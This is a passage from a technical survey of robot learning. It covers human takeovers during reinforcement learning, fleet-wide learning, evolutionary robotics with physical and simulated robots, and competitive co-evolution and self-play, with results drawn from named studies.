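With HIL-SERL, takeovers became shorter and rarer as the robot improved, and eventually stopped. With HG-DAgger, they didn't decrease consistently. HIL-SERL's robots also worked faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for robots trained by imitation, because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, while training only to imitate people doesn't reward speed.

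The robot needed takeovers for some tasks but not others. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, its success rate was 48% for inserting the memory card, 0% for the dashboard task and 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Inserting a card requires constant small adjustments, whereas a flip is mostly one quick movement that the robot can refine by itself. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

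The results are excellent, but each policy learned one task in one set-up, and a person or a script written for the purpose reset the scene. The operator also needs some skill. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because they can make the learner overestimate how well it is doing.

Later work applies takeovers to larger models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two examples: ConRFT, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and HAPO, which uses takeovers to steer a vision-language-action model away from poor movements. *ReF-HIL* (2026) keeps HIL-SERL's basic procedure, with 20 demonstrations per task and corrections through a 3D mouse, but changes how the critic learns from the person's actions.

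The company Physical Intelligence used takeovers more selectively for *π*0.6*. The model trains on both good and bad movements, each with a text label showing whether it turned out better than a set threshold. Movements from takeovers always get the "positive" label in training. When the robot is working on a task, the program gives the model the "positive" label, which makes it favour the better movements.

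Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Folding T-shirts and shorts needed no takeovers, and output rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each. Assembling cardboard boxes took 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds. If the attempts with takeovers lasted no longer than the ten-minute limit used in testing, they required at most 60 hours of supervision per round.

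Physical Intelligence found that takeovers mainly help with large mistakes and finding new solutions. Takeovers do little for finer qualities such as speed, and even experts don't correct the robot consistently. People still labelled the results and reset the scene.

### Learning across a fleet

Takeovers are hard to scale to many robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes an approach called Collective Experience Learning, in which a fleet of up to 96 two-armed robots shares one policy per task.

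People first trained a policy for each of five tasks. With demonstrations alone, the average success rate was 36.3%, and takeovers across the fleet raised it to 81.0%. The robots then practised without further demonstrations or takeovers, which raised success to 97.3% and removed 86% of the remaining failures. Most of the improvement therefore came from movements that people supplied. Each test used 120 trials on two robots that hadn't taken part in training.

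In this last stage, the policy learns by imitating the fleet's successes. When an attempt fails, a program takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end. It searches the successful attempts for the ten most similar passages, comparing the images and the positions of the robot's joints. The policy then trains more often on these passages, with another second included on either side. If one robot tilts a phone and can't fit it into its box, the policy trains more on recordings in which other robots succeeded from a similar position.

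In a test with 16 robots packing phones, training with this search raised the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%, while training without it lowered the rate to 64.2%. Training with only eight robots made the policy worse on two tasks, possibly because they recorded too few kinds of success. With 96 robots, success at packing phones reached 98.3%.

During the takeover stage, by contrast, adding robots made success level off on two tasks and fall on a third, perhaps because the operators couldn't watch so many robots closely. The operators' skill may also have limited success. When six of them did the tasks by remote control, they succeeded about 81% of the time, roughly the same as the policy trained on their takeovers.

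The final policies also beat a version of Physical Intelligence's method by 11.5 percentage points on average. But that version had only one round of training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the method could do with more.

The 96-robot run lasted one working day and produced 9,834 attempts. A fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but the system restarted each affected robot separately, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time. Operators still labelled every attempt as a success or failure, reset the scenes and watched for danger. The fleet finished 24 attempts per minute, so if labelling and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, those two tasks alone would keep 12 people busy all day.

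### Counting the human work

These studies report human work in different units, so any comparison is rough. The table shows the human work during practice divided by the gain in success.

| System | Human work during practice | Gain in success | Work per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 129 minutes of supervision per task | From 0 to 100% | 1.3 minutes |
| FIND | 360 minutes on call for eight tasks, with 30 rescues | From 55 to 71.9% | 2.7 minutes on call |
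| Fleet of 96, packing phones | 9,834 attempts to label and reset | From 79.2 to 98.3% | 515 attempts |

The HIL-SERL figure is an average over the ten tasks trained with takeovers. For FIND, a gain of 16.9 points on each of eight tasks totals 135 points, assuming the representative run improved as much as the average run.

HIL-SERL is about twice as efficient as FIND when measured by the time a person spends on site. But its operator must watch continuously, while FIND's attendant is needed only once every 12 minutes on average. If a rescue takes one minute, FIND requires about 0.2 minutes of work per point, and one person could look after several robots. So FIND saves labour only if the attendant can do something else between rescues.

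The points aren't equivalent either. HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task, while FIND improves one policy that handles eight tasks. The fleet started from a much better policy, and the last few failures are usually the hardest to remove. Its operators also did simpler work, since labelling an attempt takes less skill than steering a robot through it.

The table leaves out the work before and after practice. FIND needed 50 demonstrations per task, about twice as many as HIL-SERL. To test FIND's policy at one point in a training run, people judged 160 attempts. At the pace of the training run, those attempts would take about two hours, which is probably more hands-on work than all 30 rescues.

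## Evolution on physical robots and the evolution of bodies

On a physical robot, every controller in every generation needs a real trial. *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (Floreano and Mondada, 1994) gives the trial times for the Khepera maze experiment. Each of the 80 controllers in the population drove the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds in total. The robot then moved at random for five seconds so that the next controller didn't start where the last one had stopped.

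80 controllers × 29 seconds = 2,320 seconds, or about 39 minutes per generation

100 generations × 39 minutes = 65 hours

That is manageable for one easy task in one small arena. In *Embodied Evolution* (2002), Watson, Ficici and Pollack quote a harder example from the roboticists Maja Mataric and Dave Cliff, in which a task has five features that can vary, such as the lighting, and each has four settings. Testing a controller in every combination takes 4⁵ = 1,024 trials. At 15 seconds per trial, testing one controller takes 4.3 hours, and testing 100 controllers in each of 100 generations takes almost five years.

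Mataric and Cliff called their example exaggerated, but simulated experiments now reach similar sizes. One run in *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2025) uses about a million 30-second trials, which would take a single robot 346 days without stopping for repairs or charging. Most robot evolution therefore happens in simulators, despite the simulation-to-reality gap.

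### The Khepera experiments

The Khepera could run for 65 hours without an operator partly because it was hard to break or trap. It weighs 70 grams, has a round body that can turn in tight corners, and ran reliably for weeks while crashing into polystyrene walls. Floreano and Mondada thought that most robots of the time would have broken down or got trapped during the first generations.

At first, most controllers spun on the spot and the best ones moved forward at about 2 mm per second. By generation 50, after about 32 hours, the best drove complete laps without touching the walls. Controllers from the last generations also avoided unfamiliar objects and worked in sunlight and on other Kheperas with slightly different sensors.

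Floreano and Mondada compared the evolved controller with a simple hand-designed one that steers away from whichever side detects an obstacle. The hand-designed controller gets stuck when the sensors on both sides are equally active, because their effects cancel out. The evolved network feeds its last motor commands back into itself, so its response also depends on what the robot was just doing, and the best evolved controllers never got stuck this way.

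The two researchers described the experimenter's role as "rather small", limited to the survival criterion and the overall structure of the network. That description omits the arena, the settings of the genetic algorithm and the choice of a robot sturdy enough for the experiments. But the evolved controllers had features that nobody had planned. In Floreano and Mondada's later battery experiment, described in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, the network developed an internal map of the arena and used it to choose a path.

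### Robots that pass on their controllers

A single robot tests its controllers one after another. With 100 robots testing in parallel, Mataric and Cliff's five years would shrink to 18 days. A central computer could breed the controllers for all of them, but communication with it could become a bottleneck, and robots in a remote place would depend on one machine. Watson and colleagues therefore had the robots do the evaluation, selection and reproduction themselves, and called this embodied evolution. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) traces the term to a 1999 paper by the same group.

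The group built eight robots, each 12 cm across, with plastic food containers for bodies and Lego motors. The robots had to drive to a lamp in the middle of a 130 by 200 cm pen. Their network had only four connection strengths, each a whole number from −8 to 7, so there were 16⁴ = 65,536 possible controllers.

Each robot kept an energy level between 10 and 255, which served as its fitness and was unrelated to its battery. Reaching the lamp added 127 points. At regular opportunities, the robot broadcast one of its four numbers, chosen at random and often changed by one, with a probability of roughly its energy divided by 255. Each broadcast lowered its energy by one point. A robot within about 4 cm could pick up the signal and overwrite its own version of that number, with a probability of roughly 1 minus the receiver's energy divided by 255.

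Suppose a robot with 200 points meets one with 50. The stronger robot broadcasts with probability 0.78 and the weaker one accepts with probability 0.80, so a number passes from strong to weak with probability 0.63. In the other direction, the probability is 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.04. Successful controllers therefore spread about 15 times as readily, although neither robot receives the other's score. The score is a crude measure because a robot keeps its points when it accepts a new number, so a bad change can benefit for a while from earlier success.

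All the connection strengths started at zero, so the motors were off. The researchers had to place the robots in a tight cluster so that the first mutations could spread. The population eventually reached the lamp about as often as robots with the best hand-tuned controller, and probably more often. Watson and colleagues give a probability of 0.935 that evolution did better, just short of the usual 0.95 standard. Some evolved robots circled continuously and adjusted the size of the circle to the light, while others reversed in a small arc to correct their heading.

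| Job | One Khepera | Eight light-seeking robots |
|---|---|---|
| Write the score | Researchers | Researchers |
| Measure success | The robot's sensors and a workstation | Each robot, using a beacon above the lamp |
| Select and breed | Workstation | The robots, by broadcasting |
| Reset | Five seconds of random driving | A built-in routine that drives to the edge of the pen |
| Supply power | Cable from the ceiling | Metal strips in the floor |
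| Repair | The robot ran reliably for weeks | The robots needed almost constant care |

Embodied evolution eliminates the central computer's work and leaves the operator little to do except repairs. But it adds to the designer's work, which included building the electrified floor and programming both the reset routine and a routine for freeing stuck robots. The robots can also learn only on such a floor, and Watson and colleagues concede that places with this kind of power supply are usually not where people want to use the robots.

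A later algorithm, mEDEA, also works without the score. Each robot broadcasts its whole genome to the robots it passes. At the end of a fixed lifetime, it discards its genome and picks one at random from those it has received. A genome spreads if it keeps its robot running and brings it close to many other robots. The algorithm coped with abrupt changes in the environment, and its developers also ran it on 20 small physical robots. As with the Cyber Rodents, a designer who wants the robots to do a particular task still has to make survival depend on it.

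### Building the next generation

In these experiments, robots overwrite one another's controllers while their bodies stay the same. *Embodied Artificial Evolution* (2012) sets a stricter standard, requiring reproduction to create new physical objects and selection to eliminate old ones. Evolving bodies is attractive because a suitable body makes control easier. In *Artificial evolution of robot bodies and control*, Hart and Le Goff give the example of the human leg, whose elastic muscles and tendons adapt to the impact of the ground without signals from the nervous system.

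In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved robot bodies and controllers together in a simulator, then printed the best bodies in plastic. Many of the machines moved much as they had in simulation. The process automated the design and the production of the plastic parts, but people still inserted the motors, circuits and batteries.

Brodbeck and colleagues later automated the assembly too, and did not use a simulator. As Hart and Le Goff describe it, a "mother robot" joins cubes, some of which have motors. Each gene specifies the type of one cube, how to attach it, and the size and timing of its movement. The offspring are very simple and have no sensors, so their controllers can only repeat a fixed movement.

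The Triangle of Life, which Gusz Eiben and colleagues proposed in 2013, is a plan for a complete life cycle for evolving robots. At birth, a production system builds a robot from its genome. During infancy, the robot practises in a simplified environment, perhaps learning increasingly difficult skills. It then enters the real environment as a mature robot, where its success at its task determines its fitness. Such reproduction raises the question of who should control it, and the plan also depends on building robots quickly and cheaply.

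De Bruin and colleagues' simulated run used 200 new bodies in each of 166 generations, for a total of 33,200. If assembling each one took an hour, the run would need about 17 person-years of labour. Wheels and circuits from discarded bodies could go into new ones, but a person or machine would have to take the old robots apart.

Robots go through an infancy because a newborn's controller often does not suit its body. Hart and Le Goff point out that a population may contain wheeled, swimming and flying robots that all interbreed, so a child may resemble neither parent. Wang and colleagues note that even small changes to a body can make a learned controller useless.

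### Why evolution throws away good bodies

Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, measured how much harm this mismatch does. They simulated soft robots made of up to nine square blocks on a three-by-three grid. Each block could be rigid, soft, or a muscle that stretched either horizontally or vertically. Requiring at least three muscle blocks left 1,305,840 possible bodies. Mertan and Cheney estimated the potential of every one of these bodies by training a controller to move it across flat ground.

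They then ran three evolutionary methods 100 times each, for 10,000 generations per run, and compared the results with this map. They counted a result as near-optimal if its score was in the top 30% of the range of scores. Only 308 bodies, about one in 4,200, could reach that level.

| Method | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that ended one block away from a better body |
|---|---|---|
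| Protects younger lineages | 17 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| MAP-Elites, sorted by numbers of muscle and passive blocks | 22 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Protects newly changed bodies | 13 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

The methods failed because they evaluated new bodies too early. Suppose a body scores 3 with a controller that evolution has refined for thousands of generations. Changing one block produces a body that could score 4, but it scores only 1 with the inherited controller. Selection removes the new body before its controller can adapt to it. Mertan and Cheney compare this to the advantage of the first company in a market, since switching to a better product is costly for customers.

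A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers scored each body by its estimated potential, evolution consistently found near-optimal bodies, with half the population and a tenth of the generations. In practice nobody has those scores, because getting them means training a controller for every body.

Early scores were especially unreliable for the best bodies, whose ranking at the start of controller training had no relation to their final ranking. Some good bodies need more controller training before they perform well. The results come from one task and very small two-dimensional robots, but Mertan and Cheney cite earlier work in which larger robots were also vulnerable to small changes.

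Evolving body and controller together may keep the controller from settling on a poor way of moving, because it practises in a series of different bodies. For each of the five best bodies, the researchers trained controllers from scratch ten times with the body fixed. For two of the bodies, this training was very unlikely to match the controller that had evolved with the body. But the researchers had picked these cases from 300 evolutionary runs, and they say the comparison doesn't prove that evolving the two together helps.

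### Giving each body time to learn

An obvious remedy is to let every new body practise before selection, as in the Triangle of Life. De Bruin and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with up to 20 modules, which had 30 seconds to travel as far as possible over rough ground. Each new body got either one trial with its inherited controller or 30 trials to improve it. The robots learned by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings are worth trying next.

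The experiment also compared two survival rules. Under one, the best 200 robots among parents and offspring survived. Under the other, called generational replacement, the offspring replaced all the parents. The table shows the best score after 166 generations, averaged over 12 runs. For the middle column, the final bodies from the runs without learning each got 500 practice trials at the end.

| Survivors | No learning | Learning only at the end | Learning in every generation |
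|---|---|---|---|
| Best of parents and offspring | 8.81 | 11.10 | 12.77 |
| Offspring only | 8.75 | 9.67 | 11.81 |

Learning clearly helped when the number of bodies was the same, but it used 30 times as many trials. It made no significant difference to performance when the number of trials was equal. Evolution without learning caught up after about 2,500 generations, which is easy to run in a simulator but would mean building half a million physical bodies. Learning is much more efficient on hardware because building a body usually takes longer than running a trial.

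Learning only at the end takes even fewer trials. When the best of the parents and offspring survived, it reached 87% of the top score with about 13% of the trials. Much of those bodies' apparent weakness came from their controllers.

Generational replacement kept the population more varied, but when the robots also learned, its best robots scored lower than those under the other rule after the same number of generations. A designer who wants several different bodies to choose from might accept the lower scores.

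### Inheriting what the parent learned

*Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2025) studies robots that have only 30 trials to learn a controller. Learning from scratch did little better than picking the best of 30 random controllers. In a Lamarckian alternative, each child retested its parent's five best controllers and used the other 25 trials to look for a better one. This method gave the best results overall in 20 runs per condition, across four kinds of terrain and two types of controller. It helped mainly when the child's body closely resembled its parent's, so it does little for the radically new bodies that evolution is supposed to discover.

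Inherited skills can also be wrong for a new environment. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, evolved 100 simulated soft robots per generation for 100 generations, with 20 runs per condition. Inheriting learned controllers helped on rugged ground, even when the terrain changed between generations. It hurt when the robots had to move right in one generation and left in the next, because children started out well practised at moving the wrong way.

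Adding one sensor that indicated the required direction restored the benefit, and reinforcement learning with inheritance went from the worst of the four methods tested to the best. The improvement depended on a person noticing what information the robots lacked.

Robots can learn from others besides their parents. In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (de Bruin, Glette and colleagues, 2026), new robots started with controllers that had worked for other members of the previous generation. Over 360 million simulated trials, this generally worked better than learning alone on four tasks, including carrying a box and catching a falling one. Learning from several robots tended to work better than learning from one. Choosing teachers with similar bodies had no clear advantage over choosing the most successful ones.

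The researchers then trained new controllers from scratch for the final bodies from the three tasks with fixed starting conditions, using 500 trials for each body. The differences between the methods disappeared. Social learning had produced better controllers than learning alone, but not better bodies.

### Can evolution find bodies that designers would miss?

Mertan and Cheney's map gives some reason to think so. The number of muscle blocks in a body hardly predicts how well it moves, because their placement matters more. They describe the five best designs as unintuitive, and an engineer working from simple rules could easily overlook them.

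Evolution also missed them in 78 to 87% of runs, although there were few enough bodies to test every one. Real robots have far more possible bodies, so nobody can check what the search has missed. Giving each body more practice before selection should reduce the problem, but it leaves fewer trials for exploring new bodies.

A high score for an evolved robot is also weak evidence of a good body, as the social learning experiment showed. A fair test would give every final body the same amount of fresh training and include a body designed by an engineer. The recent experiments here compare evolutionary methods only with one another, so they can't show whether evolution produces better bodies than a good engineer would.

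For now, the practical approach is to evolve bodies in simulation, retrain the most promising ones and build only a few. This gives the designer a wider range of candidates than anyone would draw by hand. The designer still has to choose the materials and building blocks, and people also do much of the assembly.

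## Competing robots: predators, prey and self-play

An opponent that improves along with the robot can replace a sequence of increasingly hard tasks that a designer would otherwise have to plan. If predators and prey evolve together, the first predators only have to catch clumsy prey. As the predators improve, selection favours prey that are better at escaping, so the task becomes harder even though the scoring rule stays the same.

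Competition may also avoid the bootstrap problem. A random predator has almost no chance of catching an expert prey, so a population of such predators that met only this expert would score zero. Against a varied group of beginners, a few predators will probably catch prey, and selection can start from them. The opponent can also be an evolving environment instead of a robot.

### Two populations, step by step

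Competitive co-evolution usually runs two genetic algorithms side by side:

1. The computer creates a population of random predators and a population of random prey.
2. It chooses opponents for each side, often the best robots from the other side's recent generations.
3. Every predator meets the chosen prey, and every prey meets the chosen predators.
4. Each robot's fitness is its average result over these contests.
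5. Within each population, the computer copies the fittest robots with mutations to make the next generation.
6. It saves the best predator and the best prey as future opponents, then returns to step 2.

In 1994, Karl Sims used competition to evolve the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube, and the one with more control over it after eight seconds scored higher. Some creatures covered the cube, while others pushed their opponent away or knocked the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. Sims made taller creatures start further back so they couldn't win just by falling onto the cube. The lead changed many times in some runs, but in others one side evolved a good method early and its opponents never evolved a way to counter it.

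### Predators and prey on the Khepera

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano tested whether competition leads to steady improvement. They simulated two Khepera robots in a square arena 47 cm wide. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view. The prey had no camera and could sense objects only within 3 to 4 cm, with blind spots at the rear left and rear right, but it could drive twice as fast. A simple neural network connected each robot's sensors to its wheels.

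A contest ended when the predator touched the prey, or after the equivalent of 50 seconds. The winner got one point and the loser got none. Each population had 100 members, and each member met the best opponents from the previous ten generations. The 20 fittest members had five offspring each. Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times, for 100 generations each time.

Fitness alone can't show whether such robots are improving. If both sides improve equally fast, their scores stay flat. A higher predator score may only mean that the prey have become worse. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

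Nolfi and Floreano therefore held a "master tournament" after each run, testing the best predator from each of the 100 generations against the best prey from every generation. If the predators had improved, the one from generation 80 should have caught more of these prey than the one from generation 20. On average over the ten runs, neither side improved, and later robots often lost to much earlier ones.

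### How strategies go round in circles

Robots can keep beating their current opponents without getting better overall, as in a small game where strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A win earns one point and a draw earns half a point.

| Strategy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

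If everyone plays B, a mutant that plays A wins every contest and its offspring take over. C then replaces A, and B replaces C. Each newcomer scores 1 against the strategy it replaces, but its average score against all three never rises above 0.5.

The simulated Kheperas had two main strategies on each side. The table shows which robot tended to win.

| | Prey waits near a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
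|---|---|---|
| **Predator chases** | Predator | Prey |
| **Predator waits for a chance to attack** | Prey | Predator |

A chasing predator can surprise still prey from a blind spot, so prey do better by moving. Fast prey outrun a chasing predator but may run into one that waits. Once predators wait, prey that stay still are safe, and the cycle starts again. In the best run, fast-moving prey appeared at generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and returned at generations 58 and 98.

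Thomas Miconi distinguished three kinds of progress: local progress against current opponents, historical progress against earlier ones, and global progress against all possible opponents. The cycling robots made local progress with each switch, but no lasting global progress. Nobody can test a robot against every possible opponent, so researchers estimate global progress with opponents from other runs or later generations.

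The problem arose partly because the prey's poor sensors limited how far it could refine a strategy, so switching to another one worked better. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view, both predators and prey improved over the generations without any change to the algorithm.

### The same contest on real robots

Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, describe a smaller version with two physical Khepera robots. Each side had 20 controllers, and each controller met five opponents per generation. The 25 generations took about 40 hours, an average of 29 seconds for each of the 5,000 contests, including five seconds of random driving to reset the robots.

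In forty hours, the scores went through one swing, converging until about generation 15 and then moving apart again. The real robots used only some of the strategies from the simulations, because sensor noise eliminated the fragile ones.

The score for both robots depended on how long the predator took to touch the prey. The set-up couldn't measure the distance between them, so it couldn't reward predators for getting closer, as a designer might well have wanted. Further simulations showed that such a reward could have been a mistake. The best predators waited for the right moment to attack instead of trying to minimise the distance, and rewarding closeness might have discouraged this strategy.

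### Does competition find better robots than ordinary evolution?

Nolfi and Floreano used ordinary evolution to produce new opponents for each of the best co-evolved robots. In three of the four set-ups, evolution quickly found robots that beat these fixed champions.

In the fourth experiment, the arena had 13 obstacles, and both robots carried lamps and light sensors. In eight of ten attempts, evolution against a fixed expert prey failed to produce a predator that could catch it even 15% of the time. These predators had started with almost no catches, a bootstrap problem that competition avoided. In nine of ten co-evolutionary runs, the best predators caught the best prey at least 25% of the time. However, ordinary evolution still easily produced prey that escaped the best predators.

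Evolution easily produced opponents that beat most champions, and from this Nolfi and Floreano also concluded that if every strategy has a simple counter-strategy, no general solution exists, and the best a population can do is switch strategies to suit its current opponent. Cycling would then be a sensible result, not a failure. This is a fair point about their robots, but in later experiments, predators and prey with larger networks and better sensors could keep improving for much longer.

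### When one side wins every contest

Competition can also recreate the bootstrap problem in the middle of a run. If every prey escapes every predator, all the predators score zero and all the prey get the maximum score. Selection then has no fitness differences to act on in either population, which researchers call disengagement. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, calls this the Red Queen effect, though Nolfi and Floreano use that name for the moving standard of comparison.

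If fitness depends on the time until capture, selection can compare prey even when all of them get caught, but it can't compare predators that never catch anything.

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed dividing the points for beating an opponent among the robots that beat it. Suppose each opponent is worth one point. If 20 robots beat an easy opponent, each earns 0.05 points, while the only robot to beat a hard opponent earns a full point. This protects rare robots that can beat the strongest opponents, but it doesn't help once no robot wins.

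Designers also balance the contest by hand. In Simione and Nolfi's *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), the prey's wheels could turn about 18% faster than the predator's. The researchers chose these speeds so that neither side would reach the highest or lowest possible score. When they added an obstacle to the arena, they gave both robots the same top speed. The designer has to find a contest in which both sides can keep learning, instead of planning a series of tasks.

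### Keeping old opponents

Rosin and Belew also proposed a "hall of fame", an archive of the best robot from every generation. New robots compete against samples from the whole archive, so a strategy that beats only the latest opponents is less likely to spread.

Nolfi and Floreano drew ten opponents from all previous generations instead of the last ten. Scores in the master tournament now rose steadily, and the strategies became more stable. In direct contests, these robots tended to do better than those evolved against only recent opponents, but by less than expected from the tournament scores.

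When the prey had a camera, robots evolved without an archive of past opponents tended to beat those evolved with one in direct contests, although results varied widely between runs. As an archive grows, each robot meets fewer of its current opponents, so there is less pressure to respond to them. The robots may also specialize in beating the archive. A rising score against old opponents is therefore weak evidence of global progress.

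### Adding to the network instead of rewriting it

Another explanation for cycling is that robots lose old skills when they learn new ones. If a controller has a fixed number of connections, learning to dodge right may require changing the ones that made it dodge left. In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) tried to avoid this with NEAT, which starts with small networks and lets them grow.

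NEAT adds a unit by splitting an existing connection in two. The connection into the new unit gets a strength of 1, and the one out of it keeps the old strength, so the network's behaviour hardly changes at first. NEAT also groups similar networks into species, and each network competes mainly within its own species. This gives a new structure time to improve before it has to compete with the whole population.

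The test was a duel between two simulated robots in a room with food. Moving used energy and eating restored it. When the robots collided, the one with more energy won. In one run, a species had learned to rest when it was low on energy. A new unit then let it switch to an all-out attack when it had the advantage, without disturbing the resting behaviour. In another run, a robot sat still while its opponent went for the second-to-last piece of food. The robot that had sat still then reached the last piece first and had more energy when they met.

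Stanley and Miikkulainen ranked the champions of each run, adding a new champion only if it could beat every earlier entry over 288 games. They then measured how far up the rankings from runs with growing networks each method's best robot could get. A robot that could beat every entry up to the 13th of 15 would score 87%.

| Network | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | 13 | 91.4% |
| Fixed, 5 intermediate units | 7 | 80.3% |
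| Fixed, 10 intermediate units | 3 | 40.4% |

Growing networks clearly did better than large fixed ones, none of which could beat the top robot from any growing run. The smaller gap is harder to interpret because every ranking came from growing networks, and robots with growing networks had trained against similar opponents, unlike those with fixed networks. All the methods used a hall of fame, so the experiment doesn't show that growth could replace one.

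### Testing against opponents the robots didn't train on

Simione and Nolfi tried to filter out changes that help only against current opponents. Their "generalist" algorithm keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, but trains only ten robots at a time. While predators are learning, it works like this:

1. The computer groups the prey by which predators can catch them and picks the strongest prey from each of ten groups.
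2. For each chosen prey, it picks the predator that does best against it.
3. For 100 generations, each chosen predator produces one mutated copy, which replaces it if it does at least as well against the ten prey.
4. The computer tests the ten resulting predators against all 80 prey and keeps the best 80 out of the original 80 and the ten new ones.

Predators and prey swap roles every 500 generations. Suppose that after training, a predator catches 8 of its ten opponents instead of 6, but only 20 of the other 70 instead of 35. Its total falls from 41 to 28, so the new version ranks below the old one. The actual ranking also gives more weight to strong opponents.

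Simione and Nolfi ran the algorithm five times for 150,000 generations. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and predators scored higher when they caught prey quickly. The final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored 0.75 and 0.9 against predators from the same two generations. Both sides had therefore made historical progress.

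To estimate global progress, the researchers tested earlier robots against opponents from generation 150,000, which they had never met. Predators improved significantly up to generation 80,000, and prey up to generation 120,000. In a control where every robot trained against every opponent, leaving none for a separate test, there was no sustained progress of either kind. The filtered robots also did better against opponents from that control than against filtered opponents. These results are good evidence of long-term global progress, although five runs are too few to show exactly when it stopped.

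### A systematic comparison

In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared a version of the generalist method with three kinds of archive. They ran each method ten times, with the same number of simulated time steps. They then tested the best predator and the best prey from each run against all 40 opponents from the four methods. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1.

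| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of every generation's best robot | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive that discards weak opponents | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Shared archive from ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only the generalist method improved at every stage. The shared archive significantly outperformed the basic one, which suggests that the variety of opponents matters as well as their number.

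Even the best robots had weaknesses. One generally effective predator spun harmlessly in place whenever a particular prey moved back and forth. An average over many opponents can hide this kind of failure.

The comparison covers one simulated game, and Nolfi had helped to develop the winning method. Each run used 75 billion time steps of a tenth of a second, which would take one pair of physical robots about 240 years, so long-term progress of this kind still depends on simulation.

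### Self-play in reinforcement learning

In self-play, a reinforcement learner trains against itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which one side's policy is frozen while the other side learns, and then the two swap roles. As in co-evolution, a policy can become too specialised against one opponent and lose the ability to beat earlier ones.

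The remedies are similar too. In fictitious self-play, the learner faces a mixture of past opponents. Many of these opponents are too weak or too strong for the learner to learn much from, so a later version of the method selects challenging opponents more often.

*KlaskTron* (2026), an open-source platform for a physical two-player game, tests different ways of choosing opponents. A player gains one point for scoring a goal and loses one for conceding a goal or making an own-goal error. It trains against saved versions of itself, each 10% less likely to be chosen than the next newer one. Giving every saved version an equal chance worked about as well. Training only against the best opponent was unstable because the opponents weren't varied enough.

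Self-play may not produce enough variety, since all the opponents come from the same learner. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes 75% of opponents from earlier versions of the learner and the rest from a fixed pool of 20 other policies. Four of these optimize only for lap time and drive aggressively. Designers have to assemble such a pool, so they still do some of the work of planning tasks when they choose opponents.

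In robot sports, competition often starts only after other training. *HARL-A* (2025), a framework for simulated contests between different kinds of robot, teaches football in two stages. A single robot first learns to approach and move the ball, with rewards based on distance, and the opposing team appears only in the second stage. In *RoboStriker* (2026), humanoid boxers compete using movements they have already learned, so competition teaches them tactics rather than how to control every joint.

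A contest between two copies of a policy can also serve as a test. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026), two simulated humanoids with the same policy played rallies of up to 25 exchanges. Long rallies show that the robots can return the ball reliably, but not that they can win points. The researchers leave training by self-play to future work.

*Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks* (2026) studies when a robot's whole-body motion removes a choice that the rules still allow. Its learner relies on a frozen model of how the opponent will respond, and this model may become less accurate as the learner's own behaviour changes.

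### What people still decide

Competition makes it possible to use a very short score, but people still design the contest. The table gives examples from the Khepera experiments.

| Decision | What the researchers chose | Effect on the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | White walls, and a lamp above the physical arena | The predator could see the black marker on the prey, and the lamp kept its camera fast |
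| Bodies and sensors | A camera for the predator, double speed for the prey | Giving the prey a camera too made progress last longer |
| Rules | A time limit for each contest | The prey could win by surviving until time ran out |
| Winning | The predator touches the prey | The predator could wait instead of chasing |
| Opponents | The best robots of recent generations | Robots could succeed without remembering how to beat older ones |

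The researchers added the lamp because the predator's camera updated more slowly in dim light, and in early trials the prey had exploited this to avoid being caught. The score was correct, but the arena gave the prey an unintended advantage.

People also have to make sure that winning requires the skill they want, and choose which robot to keep at the end. The newest robot isn't always the best. In the physical experiment, the best predator and the best prey in the master tournament both came from generation 20, five generations before the run ended.

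## Generating the tasks and environments

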